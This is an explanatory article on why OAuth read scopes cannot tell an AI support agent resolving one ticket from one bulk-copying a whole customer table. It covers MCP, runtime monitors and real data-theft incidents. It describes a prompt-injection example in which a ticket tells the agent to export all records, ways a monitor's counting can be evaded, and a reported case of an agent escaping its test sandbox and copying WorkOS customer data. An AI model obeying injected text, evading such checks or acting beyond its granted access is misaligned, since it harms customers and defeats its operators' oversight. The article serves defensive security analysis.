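# Token scope and session intent: why a read permission cannot tell one support ticket from bulk copying of customer records

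## What does a read scope allow an AI agent to do?

OAuth 2.0 is a web standard that lets a program use a person's data at an online service without having their password. The person approves a kind of access, such as reading customer records, and the program receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with every request. The token has a scope, a label that names the kind of access approved. Companies now give these tokens to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to look up and when. The scope is the same whether the agent reads one record to settle a complaint or every record the company holds.

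### How OAuth grants access

Before OAuth, a program that needed somebody's data usually needed their password as well. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which defines the standard, lists the problems this caused. The program had to store the password and could use it to reach far more data than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. In Hardt's example of how OAuth solves this, a printing service needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in at a server the site trusts and approves the access, and the printing service gets its own credential.

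OAuth has names for the parties. The resource owner is whoever can grant access to the data, either a person or an administrator acting for a company. The client is the program that wants the access. An authorization server issues tokens, and a resource server holds the data, though one machine may do both jobs. In the most common arrangement they deal with each other like this:

1. The client sends the resource owner to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants. The owner signs in, sees the request and approves it.
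2. The authorization server gives the client a short-lived code as evidence of the approval. At Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, the code lasts 120 seconds.
3. The client returns the code, together with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token.
4. The client sends the token with each request to the resource server.
5. The resource server checks that the token is valid and compares its scopes with the scope that the requested action needs. According to the online guide *The Resource Server*, the server must refuse if the needed scope is missing. Otherwise it returns the data.

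A background program can get a token without a browser by presenting its own secret, in what OAuth calls the client credentials flow. No one has to approve the request at that moment, because the program's access was arranged earlier.

The token can be a reference number that the server looks up, or it can contain the full permission, signed so that nobody can alter it. Either way, it represents a scope and a lifetime. The standard lets each service name its own scopes, so a label like `customers.read` means whatever that service has programmed its server to check.

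Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that any party in possession can use, so the resource server accepts one from whoever presents it, without further proof. Short lifetimes limit the damage if a token leaks. Zendesk's *Migrating from API tokens to OAuth access tokens* gives default lifetimes of 30 minutes for an access token and 30 days for the refresh token issued with it. The client can trade the refresh token for a new access token and a new refresh token, so one approval in a browser can keep a program supplied with tokens for as long as it keeps renewing them.

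### How an agent uses the token

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define AI agents as software that incorporates language models and can plan and carry out actions on its own, given a user's input and the context. This matters for permissions because an agent's model selects its requests during the work, while a programmer decides in advance which requests a billing program will make. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an article from a company that sells login and permission software, describes a support agent that, within one task, reads tickets, summarises a customer's history, issues a partial refund, opens an internal ticket and posts an update to the chat program Slack. Two runs of the same prompt on the same data can produce different sequences of calls.

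In a tool call, the model produces the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The software around the model turns this into a network request, attaches the token, sends the request to the server, and returns the result to the model. A careful design keeps the token out of the model's input, although Auth0 notes that many real systems expose tokens to the model through their tool settings.

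The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used common format for tool calls. Its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when they released a new version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that supports MCP publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the required format for its inputs. The agent's software fetches the list and then sends a `tools/call` request whenever the model picks a tool. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the specification's chapter on these calls, describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

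*Authorization* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's chapter on access, bases permissions on OAuth 2.1, a revision that Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt were still drafting in September 2026. A server need not use OAuth, but one that does acts as an OAuth resource server, and the agent's software must send a bearer token in every request. If the token lacks a scope, the server should return an error that names the missing one. The agent's software can then ask for a new token. It should request the old scopes together with the new, to keep permissions it needs for other work, so an agent's scopes tend to accumulate.

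The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. Earlier versions linked requests with a session identifier, but each request is now independent. A server that wants to connect one call with the next has to issue its own identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, and rely on the model to pass it back. From here on, "session" instead means all the calls an agent makes while working on one task, from the user's request to the end of the work. MCP does not mark where such a session begins or ends.

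### Two sessions with one token

Suppose a company keeps 200,000 customer records on a server that its support agent reaches through MCP. Any customer may open a ticket, so the agent's account can see every record. When the company installed the agent, an administrator approved a single scope, `customers.read`. The authorization server now issues tokens like this one, in the layout Zendesk uses:

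```json
{
  "access_token": "q8ZtR4mWc1yVb7LkE2sN",
  "token_type": "bearer",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "expires_in": 1800
}
```

The last line gives the lifetime in seconds, which is half an hour.

In session A, an employee on the support desk asks the agent to resolve ticket 8123, a complaint from customer 4711 about a double charge. The agent makes three reads. It fetches the customer's account details, then the recent charges, then any refunds already paid. The second of these requests looks like this:

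```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer q8ZtR4mWc1yVb7LkE2sN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_customers

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_customers",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "4711",
                          "include": "charges"}}}
```

In session B, the same agent with the same token pages through the whole table, 200 records at a time. Its first request is:

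```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer q8ZtR4mWc1yVb7LkE2sN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_customers

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_customers",
            "arguments": {"offset": 0,
                          "limit": 200}}}
```

(Both examples omit some details about the client software that MCP also requires.) The next request starts at record 200, the one after that at 400, and the last at 199,800, for a total of 1,000 calls. At one call every 1.8 seconds, the agent finishes within the half hour before its token expires. A slower agent can renew the token and continue.

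Apart from a serial number, the two requests differ only in their arguments. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the operator, which is the type of call (here `read_customers`), from the operands, which are the specific values in it, such as customer number 4711, or a starting point and a page size. The scope `customers.read` covers the operator, so both sessions pass the check.

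### How coarse real read scopes are

The invented scope is no broader than those in commercial use. In *Announcing more granular OAuth client scopes* (August 2026), for example, Zendesk acknowledged that its earlier scopes were broader and could lead programs to request more access than they required. It added new scopes and let administrators restrict which ones each program may request. Programs already in use are unaffected until an administrator sets such a restriction.

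Zendesk's *OAuth Tokens for Grant Types* lists more than fifty scopes. The broadest read scope, `read`, gives access to all data. The narrower `tickets:read` covers tickets, including their contents, comments, conversation history and audit trail, and `users:read` covers user profiles. An administrator can now let an agent read tickets but not, say, security settings. None of the listed scopes limits access to a single ticket or customer. Zendesk warns in its migration guide that a program that requests a token without naming a scope gets read and write access to everything.

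Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records, has even broader scopes. In Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values*, a single scope, `api`, gives access to the logged-in user's account through both the REST API, usually used to look up individual records, and Bulk API 2.0, designed to move large sets of them. Another scope, `full`, covers all data the user can access.

Shopify, which hosts online shops, comes closer to limiting individual records. Its `read_customers` scope grants access to customer data as a type, much as Zendesk's scopes do. But `read_orders` reaches only orders from the last 60 days, and most outside developers must describe their app to Shopify and explain why they need older ones. Another scope, `read_marketplace_orders`, returns only the orders that came through the app itself. These limits depend on an order's age or the app that brought it in,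 and they stay the same from one support ticket to the next.

Scopes are often used alongside roles and row-level filters, and the three are easily confused. A scope limits what a program may do on somebody's behalf. A role is a set of permissions that an organisation gives to a person or an account because of its job, such as support staff or accountant. A row-level filter is a database rule that determines which records an account can see. These controls apply together, so a program with Salesforce's `full` scope still sees only what its user may see. As Ibrahim and Li point out, scopes do not define the user's own permissions, and the resource server still makes the actual decision. In the example company, neither a role nor a filter narrows the support agent's access, because its job may require any of the 200,000 records.

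### Purpose, intent and misuse

What separates session A from session B is the reason for the reading, and a few more terms are needed to talk about that.

The purpose of an action is what it is meant to achieve. In session A, the purpose is to resolve ticket 8123. Session B has no stated purpose so far, but it could have a good one. A manager moving the company to a new database might ask the agent for a full copy of the table, and the agent would make the same 1,000 calls.

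Expressed intent is narrower, covering only what the user asked for in words that the system can trust came from the user. In session A, these are the employee's instructions to resolve the ticket. The employee may want something else, but software cannot check unstated wishes, so only the words count. The text of the ticket is the reason for the work, but it is not expressed intent because the customer wrote it and the agent is not working for the customer.

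Over-reading means reading more data than the task needs. An agent that pages through the whole table to resolve ticket 8123 has over-read, even if it then discards everything except the record of customer 4711. Exfiltration means moving data out to someone who should not have it. Either can happen without the other. An agent can over-read 200,000 records without sending them anywhere. It can also exfiltrate a single record that it needed to read, by mailing customer 4711's billing details to a stranger.

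Prompt injection can cause either. An attacker plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Ibrahim and Li describe malicious instructions hidden in a document that cause an agent to exfiltrate data. On a support desk, anyone who can open a ticket can write, under a complaint about a double charge, that the agent should first fetch all customer records and send them to an outside address.

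## Why does the permission check answer both requests the same way?

The check uses only part of each request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents, includes sample code for it, a function that takes a token and the name of a required scope. The function decodes the token, splits the scope field into a list, and raises an error if the required name is missing. Customer numbers and page sizes cannot affect the result, because the function has no input for them.

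### The check as a function

The rule can be written like this:

```
check(token, operator) = allow   if the token is valid and
                                 scope_for(operator) is in scopes(token)
                         refuse  otherwise
```

Here `scope_for` is the server's own table, which assigns a scope to each type of call. For `read_customers` it gives `customers.read`.

Session A's second call and session B's first call have the same token and operator. They differ only in their operands, which the permission check does not take as input. The check gives the same output for the same inputs, so while the token is valid the server must allow both calls or refuse both. The same is true of the other 999 calls in session B.

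No setting of this check can stop only session B. An administrator can revoke the token or remove the scope, but either step also stops session A.

The scope check cannot distinguish one action taken with a bearer token from any other that the token's scope permits. Sharma and colleagues go further and write that the server cannot either. That is too strong, because the server has to read the operands to know which records to return. It does not use them in deciding whether to allow the call.

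### Five missing facts

Several facts would help to tell work on a support ticket from bulk copying, and the function has no input for any of them:

1. which record the call requests
2. how many records the session has already obtained
3. where the data will go
4. whose instruction prompted the call
5. what the reading is for

The record is the easiest detail to add to the check, since its number is already in the request. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites existing systems that evaluate a request's parameters, the agent's identity and the circumstances of the call before an operation runs. The company could use such a check to refuse any request for more than one customer at a time.

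Counting records requires storing data between calls and knowing which calls belong together. MCP does not mark sessions, so the agent's software or a gateway in front of the server has to supply an identifier. The call history is not hard to collect. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests rules that depend on earlier calls, such as one that forbids an irreversible action on an object without prior approval for that object. The study needed no live agent because existing benchmarks publish logs. One of them, AgentDojo, tests agents against planted instructions and supplies about 36,700 recorded runs.

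The customer-records server cannot observe where the data goes next. It returns the records to the agent's software, and if the agent then emails them, the email goes through a different server. A gateway that handles all the agent's calls could observe both steps. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that checks for calls that are plausible individually but unsafe in combination. The system classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and did substantially worse without its rules about combinations and about whether a call fits the task. Twenty scenarios is a small test, but it shows that a check can use this information.

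In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) varied only the source of an instruction. Ray made two versions of each of 123 calls from AgentDojo's tasks, keeping the call and the surrounding text identical. One version presented the instruction as the user's request, and the other presented it as the output of a tool, which has no authority to give instructions. Language models rated how risky each version was, and Ray counted how often a model rated the unauthorised version as riskier, with ties counting as half.

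A judge that considered only the call would score 50 per cent, because the two calls are the same. When models were also given the source of the instruction, the smallest still scored 50 per cent, one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 56 per cent, and one with 7 billion scored 97 per cent. So a check can use the source of an instruction if it has a reliable record of it. The experiment provided that record, but an agent's software would have to keep its own, and keep text from a customer's ticket separate from the employee's request.

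### Why purpose is different

A richer check could use which record is requested, how many records are read, where the data goes and where the instruction came from. Purpose is harder to check, because two sessions can match on all four and still have different purposes.

Suppose the employee who asks the agent to resolve ticket 8123 knows customer 4711 personally and wants to see what the customer has been buying. The ticket is real, so the employee types the usual request, and the agent makes the same three reads and shows the results on the same screen. Nothing in the log differs from an honest session. Likewise, in Session B, a manager who is moving the company to a new database and one who plans to take the customer list to a competitor can make the same request for a full copy, and the agent will make the same 1,000 calls for either.

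Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, find this limit even in cryptography designed to make a key work only for its intended task. A $50 payment to a merchant may settle an invoice or be a bribe. A mechanism can restrict the merchant, amount and date, which are visible when somebody uses the key, but it cannot restrict the reason for the payment. Mittal and Thakkar therefore prove their guarantees against a declared list of intended operations, and they leave the people who write the list to judge whether it captures the human purpose.

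Knowing where data goes does not show what it is for either. *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026) treats destination and purpose as independent: controls on where data flows cannot distinguish flows made for different purposes, and controls on purpose do not by themselves prevent disclosure to the wrong recipient. In the example of the curious employee, the data goes where it should, so a control on destination would not catch the misuse.

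An auditor can still use a log to rule out a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives the example of a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to the physician's own private practice for analysis. If the X-ray had already settled the diagnosis, the referral did nothing for the patient, and an auditor can conclude that it was not for treatment. If the diagnosis was still open, a physician who cared only about treatment would have made the referral, but so might one who wanted the fee. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance, although an auditor can sometimes prove a violation.

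Likewise, a support desk doesn't need to copy 200,000 records to resolve one complaint about a double charge, so session B's log rules out ticket 8123 as the session's purpose. Session A's log is consistent with work on the ticket but cannot prove that the records were read for that reason.

### What memory adds

Session B has been easy to spot so far because its first call requests 200 records. It could instead begin with the same three reads of customer 4711 that session A makes, then move on to customers 4712 and 4713, one at a time.

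A monitor with memory bases its decision on the history of the session as well as on the next call:

```
monitor(history, next call) = allow or refuse
```

The two sessions have identical histories through the end of the third call, so the monitor has to treat them alike up to that point, however much it stores. It can tell them apart only at the fourth call, when session B moves on to another customer and session A has already finished.

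By then the server has returned the data from the first three calls. Mittal and Thakkar point out that no key can take back information that somebody already holds in readable form. Memory can therefore limit how much a session copies after it departs from the task, but it cannot recover what the session read before then, which here is one customer's data. If honest sessions sometimes need five customers' data, the monitor has to let a dishonest session read that much too.

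### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the general limits of such monitors long before AI agents existed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps as they happen and halt the program if it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems are of this kind. They cannot know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. From this, Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet if a monitor is to enforce it:

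1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If the rule rejects an unfinished run, it also rejects every continuation of that run. The program might stop at any moment, so a monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. If the rule rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property, the technical term for a rule whose violation shows at a definite step, after which nothing can repair it.

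Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. Reading a file moves it to the second, which has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

"At most five customers per session" works in much the same way. The monitor keeps a list of the customer numbers read and refuses the first call that would take the list past five. The monitor needs only this session's calls, and no later call can lower the count. Session A reads one customer and passes. Session B fails at its first call if that call requests 200 records, or at the sixth customer if it reads them one at a time.

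Basin and colleagues (2012) likewise include history-dependent access rules among those that Schneider's monitors can enforce. Ray extends the result to AI agents, with a gate that decides on each tool call before it takes effect. The gate can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory and available facts allow it to track. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on the total an agent may transfer to any one recipient. Current designs such as *Trident* (2026) have the same structure. *Trident*'s policy is a set of allowed sequences of calls. The monitor checks its conditions before each call and updates its memory after the call succeeds.

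These guarantees depend on the monitor recognising every relevant action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that whoever writes a rule against sending has to find them all. A limit of five customers fails if the agent can get the same records through a reporting tool whose use the monitor does not count, or if it can reset the count by starting a new session.

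The rule "Read customer records only to resolve tickets" depends on why the employee reads the records. It would have to accept session A's three reads when the employee is doing the job and reject the same three reads when the employee is merely curious. A rule about series of calls gives only one verdict for each series, so this cannot be a rule of that kind.

A stricter rule cannot stand in for a rule about purpose, because somebody could make any permitted read for the wrong reason. The only rule that guarantees the right purpose is one that permits no reads. Schneider shows that stricter rules can stand in for some other rules that monitors cannot enforce exactly. For instance, whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done had the secret been different, which a monitor cannot observe. The monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, though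 this also stops some harmless runs.

More powerful monitors do not help either, because they too can base their decisions only on the calls. Schneider's monitors can only halt a program, whereas others can hold an action back and release it later. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, which a gate that must decide at once cannot do.

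A company has to choose a rule about calls that approximates the purpose. For example, it might let the agent read only the records of customers with an open ticket. Such a rule can fail in two ways, which Mittal and Thakkar define as permitting an operation that the issuer did not intend and refusing one that the issuer did. The open-ticket rule would let the curious employee through and block an honest employee who needs to compare the double charge with another customer's account.

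### Would finer scopes solve the problem?

One remedy is to split the scope. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has separate scopes for reading data and for exporting it to other systems, and its example reporting agent has only the read scope. The support company could likewise put bulk requests under a new scope, `customers.export`, and let `customers.read` return one customer at a time. Session B's original first call would then fail.

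This helps, but an agent can still export the records by reading them one at a time. At one call every 1.8 seconds, reading 200,000 customer records would take 100 hours instead of half an hour, and would use about 200 tokens that each last half an hour. The delay gives the company more time to notice. But each call still passes the check just as session A's calls do, and an agent that makes 20 calls at once would finish in five hours.

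The company may also have good reasons to grant both scopes. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that holds scopes for reading, exporting, creating and deleting records because it helps with several kinds of work. A user who asks it to show and summarise recent records has given it no reason to export anything, but the agent's token still permits an export. Splitting the scopes therefore protects the company only while the agent lacks the export scope.

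Sharma and colleagues argue that splitting scopes until each one fits a single task cannot work, because a scope specifies a type of call while a task also fixes the values in it. If the support company wanted a separate scope for each customer and each of the three kinds of data that session A reads, it would need 600,000 scopes. Amounts and dates are also a problem, because they vary continuously and a scope can only divide them into bands. A scope for transfers up to $500 still lets an agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

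Other values are not known until the work is under way. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a Citibank balance to an account at Chase. Nobody can put the amount into a scope beforehand, because it depends on the balance Citibank's server returns. Similarly, the support employee's request mentions ticket 8123, but the agent learns the customer's number, 4711, only when it opens the ticket.

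Sharma and colleagues also simulated calls that kept the right type but changed the amount or the recipient, and scope checks allowed all of them. Scopes work this way by definition, so the test illustrates the argument more than it adds to it. They argue that asking the user to confirm each call would not solve the problem, because people cannot check a stream of technical requests and end up turning on automatic approval.

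The argument is strong against any fixed list of scopes approved in advance, but weaker against permissions created during the task. Once the agent has opened the ticket, the number 4711 is known, and a server could issue a permission for that customer alone. Sharma and colleagues themselves built a system that works out from the user's request which calls are permitted and with what values.

### What scopes and filters do achieve

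Scopes still limit what an agent can do, and a well-chosen scope prevents a good deal of harm. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can look up flights but whose token gives it no access to unrelated personal and company data. If one broad scope covered all of these, anyone who stole the token or misled the agent would gain access to all of them. In the support company, an agent with only `customers.read` cannot delete an account or change a refund, even if a malicious ticket tells it to.

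Servers can also limit what they return within a scope. Ping Identity's *PingAuthorize API Reference* describes an access-control product that can let a program read a record but not all of its fields. A support agent could then see a customer's charges without the full card number, and even a copy of the whole table would contain no full card numbers.

The data a token can reach also depends on the account behind it. *RS Clauses re access token*, a discussion of wording for FAPI 2, a stricter security profile for OAuth, includes a proposed rule that a server return only the data identified by the combination of the token's scope and the party associated with it. If that party is a single bank customer, a thief who uses the token to read everything it allows gets only that customer's data. The same limit applies in OAuth's original example of printing photos.

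On a support desk, the token belongs to an agent that may have to help any customer. The company could divide its customers equally among ten regions and give each region's agent its own account, with a row-level filter that hides the other regions. A stolen token would then expose 20,000 records instead of 200,000, but an agent could still use the same scope to read one customer's record or all 20,000 in its region.

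## What happened when valid access was used to copy customer records?

In three campaigns between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers copied customer records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. In each campaign, they used OAuth tokens that belonged to an outside program connected to Salesforce and that the companies had approved for other work. The attackers did not have to bypass Salesforce's permission check, because the tokens were valid and gave read access to the records.

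### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat tool that businesses put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Many businesses linked it to Salesforce using OAuth tokens that Drift held, and attackers obtained those tokens. Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts began as early as 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords and access keys. They queried accounts, users, sales opportunities and cases, Salesforce's name for support tickets.

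The attackers used ordinary queries. They first counted the records of each type, and later requested up to 10,000 cases in a single query. The 10,000 limit is an operand, like the page size in session B.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a minute-by-minute account. The attackers first signed in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and listed the types of data there. Over the next four days they studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases, counted them, and looked up Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August they used a Bulk API 2.0 job to copy the text of the support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. Bulk API 2.0 falls under the same `api` scope as the small queries.

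The text included whatever customers had written to the support desk. Cloudflare searched it, found 104 access tokens for its own services, and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. At Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, the attackers reached only a small subset of the support cases.

The attackers deleted the bulk job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the theft from the logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that such deletions left the logs intact. Nobody at Cloudflare noticed the copying while it happened. Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the bulk job. Cloudflare puts the number of affected organisations in the hundreds.

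### Gainsight, November 2025

Gainsight's software, which helps companies keep their customers, also connects to Salesforce. On 19 November 2025 Salesforce contacted Gainsight about odd requests. According to Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, the requests used tokens issued to Gainsight's connector but came from outside Gainsight's systems and network addresses. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reported that Salesforce revoked all the tokens and withdrew the apps. At the time, Salesforce said only that the activity might have exposed some customers' data. Microsoft's researchers later described bulk queries and mass copying of accounts, contacts and support cases.

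Gainsight describes two events at least two years apart, and the later one was the reuse of older tokens in October and November 2025. Outside investigators could not find out where the tokens had leaked from. They found no evidence that the leak began in Gainsight's systems, but its logs went back only one year, so they could not have shown an earlier theft.

### Klue, June 2026

Klue collects information about its customers' competitors and sends it to the customers' sales staff through Salesforce. On 11 June 2026 attackers added their own code to the service that links Klue to its customers' systems and collected the tokens stored there, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026).

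In *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, McCabe and Feminella (2026) describe what happened next in systems monitored by their employer, the security company ReliaQuest. Automated scripts listed the types of data available and then paged through the results for almost 24 hours. In at least one system, the attackers sent nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. In another, the extraction lasted more than six hours.

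Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) explains that Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request. The attackers therefore had to fetch large tables a page at a time, as session B does. At that limit, 1,000 requests could return up to two million records. The true figure may be far lower, and investigators were still counting when McCabe and Feminella wrote.

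Huntress (2026), a security company and Klue customer, lost business contacts, price quotes, subscription details and its sales staff's notes. It found no loss of passwords or payment card data. The attackers later published the files, and Huntress concluded that they had exported everything they could reach, whether or not it was useful. One file, named after the payment company Stripe, came from a connection that Huntress had installed but never used, and it contained little more than dates.

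The permission determined how much data the attackers could steal. Datadog found that some of their requests failed because the account lacked permission to read the requested table. A narrower permission would have protected more data, but not the types that the integration needed for its normal work.

Other victims reported similar losses. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about security threats, believed the attackers had obtained clients' names and email addresses and perhaps some contract information. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists more than a dozen organisations that had confirmed they were affected. It includes support case data among what the attackers took. A second group that claimed to have the data named nearly 200 companies, but Huntress had not verified its claim.

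### Did the copying look like normal traffic?

The Klue theft was discovered faster than the Drift one. Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, the day after the copying began, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. Salesforce (2026) said its security teams had detected unusual activity involving the app. Klue issued a general alert on 13 June, but it did not identify the affected customers. On 16 June, Huntress staff began to receive emails saying that someone had downloaded the company's data, and Huntress confirmed this by searching its query logs.

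In July 2026 Microsoft reviewed the previous year's Salesforce thefts, including all three campaigns, and wrote that the malicious activity "often appeared indistinguishable from legitimate Salesforce usage". The attackers worked through trusted accounts and approved applications, so checks on who was signing in had little to detect.

McCabe and Feminella write that the volume and pace of the Klue queries pointed to bulk copying rather than routine traffic. Datadog found another sign in bursts of failed requests. These came from queries that were too broad for the tables they addressed, which a working integration would not normally send.

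Both views can be right, because they concern different evidence. Microsoft was describing what a check on accounts and sign-ins can detect. The other two examined long series of requests, knowing that an attack had taken place. Any single request could have come from the real integration, but the number of requests and the total data requested revealed the theft.

Unusual volume is also easier to recognise for some programs than for others. An integration that copies a large table every night reads a lot even when nothing is wrong, whereas a support agent that usually reads one customer's data stands out as soon as it reads a thousand customers' data. The thefts described here were all noticed, so they probably make detection look easier than it is. A thief who copied slowly enough might still be undetected. McCabe and Feminella interpret the first, steadier stage of the Klue copying as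 an attempt to blend in. All three companies also sell monitoring products, which gives them a reason to present monitoring as the solution.

### Tying a token to its holder

The three Salesforce campaigns were failures of authentication, the step that establishes who is making a request. Salesforce accepted each token from someone who had no right to use it. A defender of scopes could fairly argue that the server should have refused the attackers' first request, so how much they could read should never have mattered.

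The server could not refuse on that ground because an ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has it. A sender-constrained token works only together with proof that the sender also holds a particular cryptographic key. RFC 9449, an internet standard from 2023, defines one way to do this, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP:

1. The client creates a pair of keys. It signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key.
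2. When the client requests a token, it sends a signed message along with the public key. The authorization server ties the new token to a fingerprint of that key.
3. With each later request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof. The proof contains the type of web request (such as `POST`), the address, the time, a unique serial number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The resource server checks that the signature comes from the right key and that the proof is recent and matches the request. If any of this fails, it refuses.

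A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature. A thief who also steals a proof gains little, because the proof works only for one type of request to one address and soon expires. A server that records each proof's serial number can also reject a reused proof.

How much it would have helped to tie tokens to private keys depends on where the keys were stored. In the Gainsight case, the requests came from outside the company's systems and used tokens that had leaked at some unknown point. If those tokens had been tied to keys, the attacker could not have used them without the keys as well. The same is true of Drift, although a service that stores tokens and keys together may lose both at once.

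Klue is a harder case because the attackers were running their own code inside the service that made the genuine requests. Hardware can store a key and sign messages without revealing it, but code with access to that hardware can still use it to sign. DPoP could have forced the attackers to work through Klue's own servers and ended their access once Klue removed their code, but it would not have stopped them from reading records before then.

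Cloudflare, McCabe and Feminella recommend a simpler control, accepting an integration's requests only from known network addresses. This would have blocked the requests in the Gainsight case. Like DPoP, it checks where a request comes from but does not limit how much the sender may read.

Neither control can distinguish session A from session B. The support agent is the rightful holder of its token, runs on the company's own machines and would sign every call in both sessions. A DPoP proof includes the request's type and address but not its body, which is where the sessions differ. Both sessions send `POST` requests to the same address, so apart from the signature their proofs would differ only in the time and the serial number.

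### Coinbase: the rightful holders

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed a theft of customer data by support workers who used their own access, not a stolen token. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to those affected, describes them as a small number of individuals who worked for the company at overseas support locations. Criminals had bribed them. Fortune (2025) reported that TaskUs, a contractor that supplied support staff, had dismissed two people in January. TaskUs believed they had been recruited as part of a wider criminal campaign.

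The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) lists 69,461 people as affected. The data could include names, addresses, dates of birth, images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories. A caller with these details could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to move their money. The thieves also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay.

The support workers could see only the last four digits of a customer's social security number and a masked bank account number, and they had no access to passwords or to the keys that control funds. These limits made the stolen records less useful but did not reduce how many records the workers could open.

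Coinbase says that it discovered the misuse by monitoring whether staff opened customer information only when they needed it. Sources differ on when this happened. The Maine notice dates the breach from 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, but Fortune, citing a regulatory filing, places the January dismissals less than a month after Coinbase discovered a theft. The later date may be when Coinbase learned from the extortion demand how the individual incidents were connected. If so, Coinbase could detect that a worker was misusing access several months before it understood how much data had been taken.

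Tying a key to each worker's login would not have stopped the copying, because the right people were logged in. Like the curious employee who looks up customer 4711, they made requests that their job allowed. The Coinbase case is therefore better evidence than the token thefts that valid access can be used for the wrong purpose. It is indirect evidence about AI agents, because the workers had been bribed and were using staff accounts rather than OAuth scopes. An agent can read too much without being bribed, and it can open records far faster than a person can.

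### WorkOS: a theft by an AI agent

In October 2026 an AI agent copied customer records in bulk from WorkOS, which sells login and permission software. Nobody had granted the agent the access it used. WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that the intruder had used AI to automate the attack. Four days later, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explained that there had been no malicious intent. A security researcher had been running an agent on hacking tests when it escaped its isolated environment.

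The agent reached an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and customer teams use to look up accounts. The tool should not have been open to the internet, and it accepted a weak, predictable credential meant only for development. The agent first got in on 25 October. On 30 October it retrieved records in rapid succession, which was possible because the tool did not limit the rate of requests. The data included contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. The researcher told WorkOS that all of the data had since been deleted and none of it shared.

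An unusual volume of queries to the customer database revealed the agent's copying. An employee noticed heavy use of one of the connected systems, and WorkOS traced it to the tool. By then the bulk retrieval was over. The agent had also had access for five days without anyone noticing, so the query volume did not reveal the break-in itself.

The case is mainly one of weak authentication, because the credential was never meant to work on the live system. It is relevant here because, once the agent was in, a tool meant for staff to look up accounts returned records in bulk without checking whether the caller was using it for that purpose.

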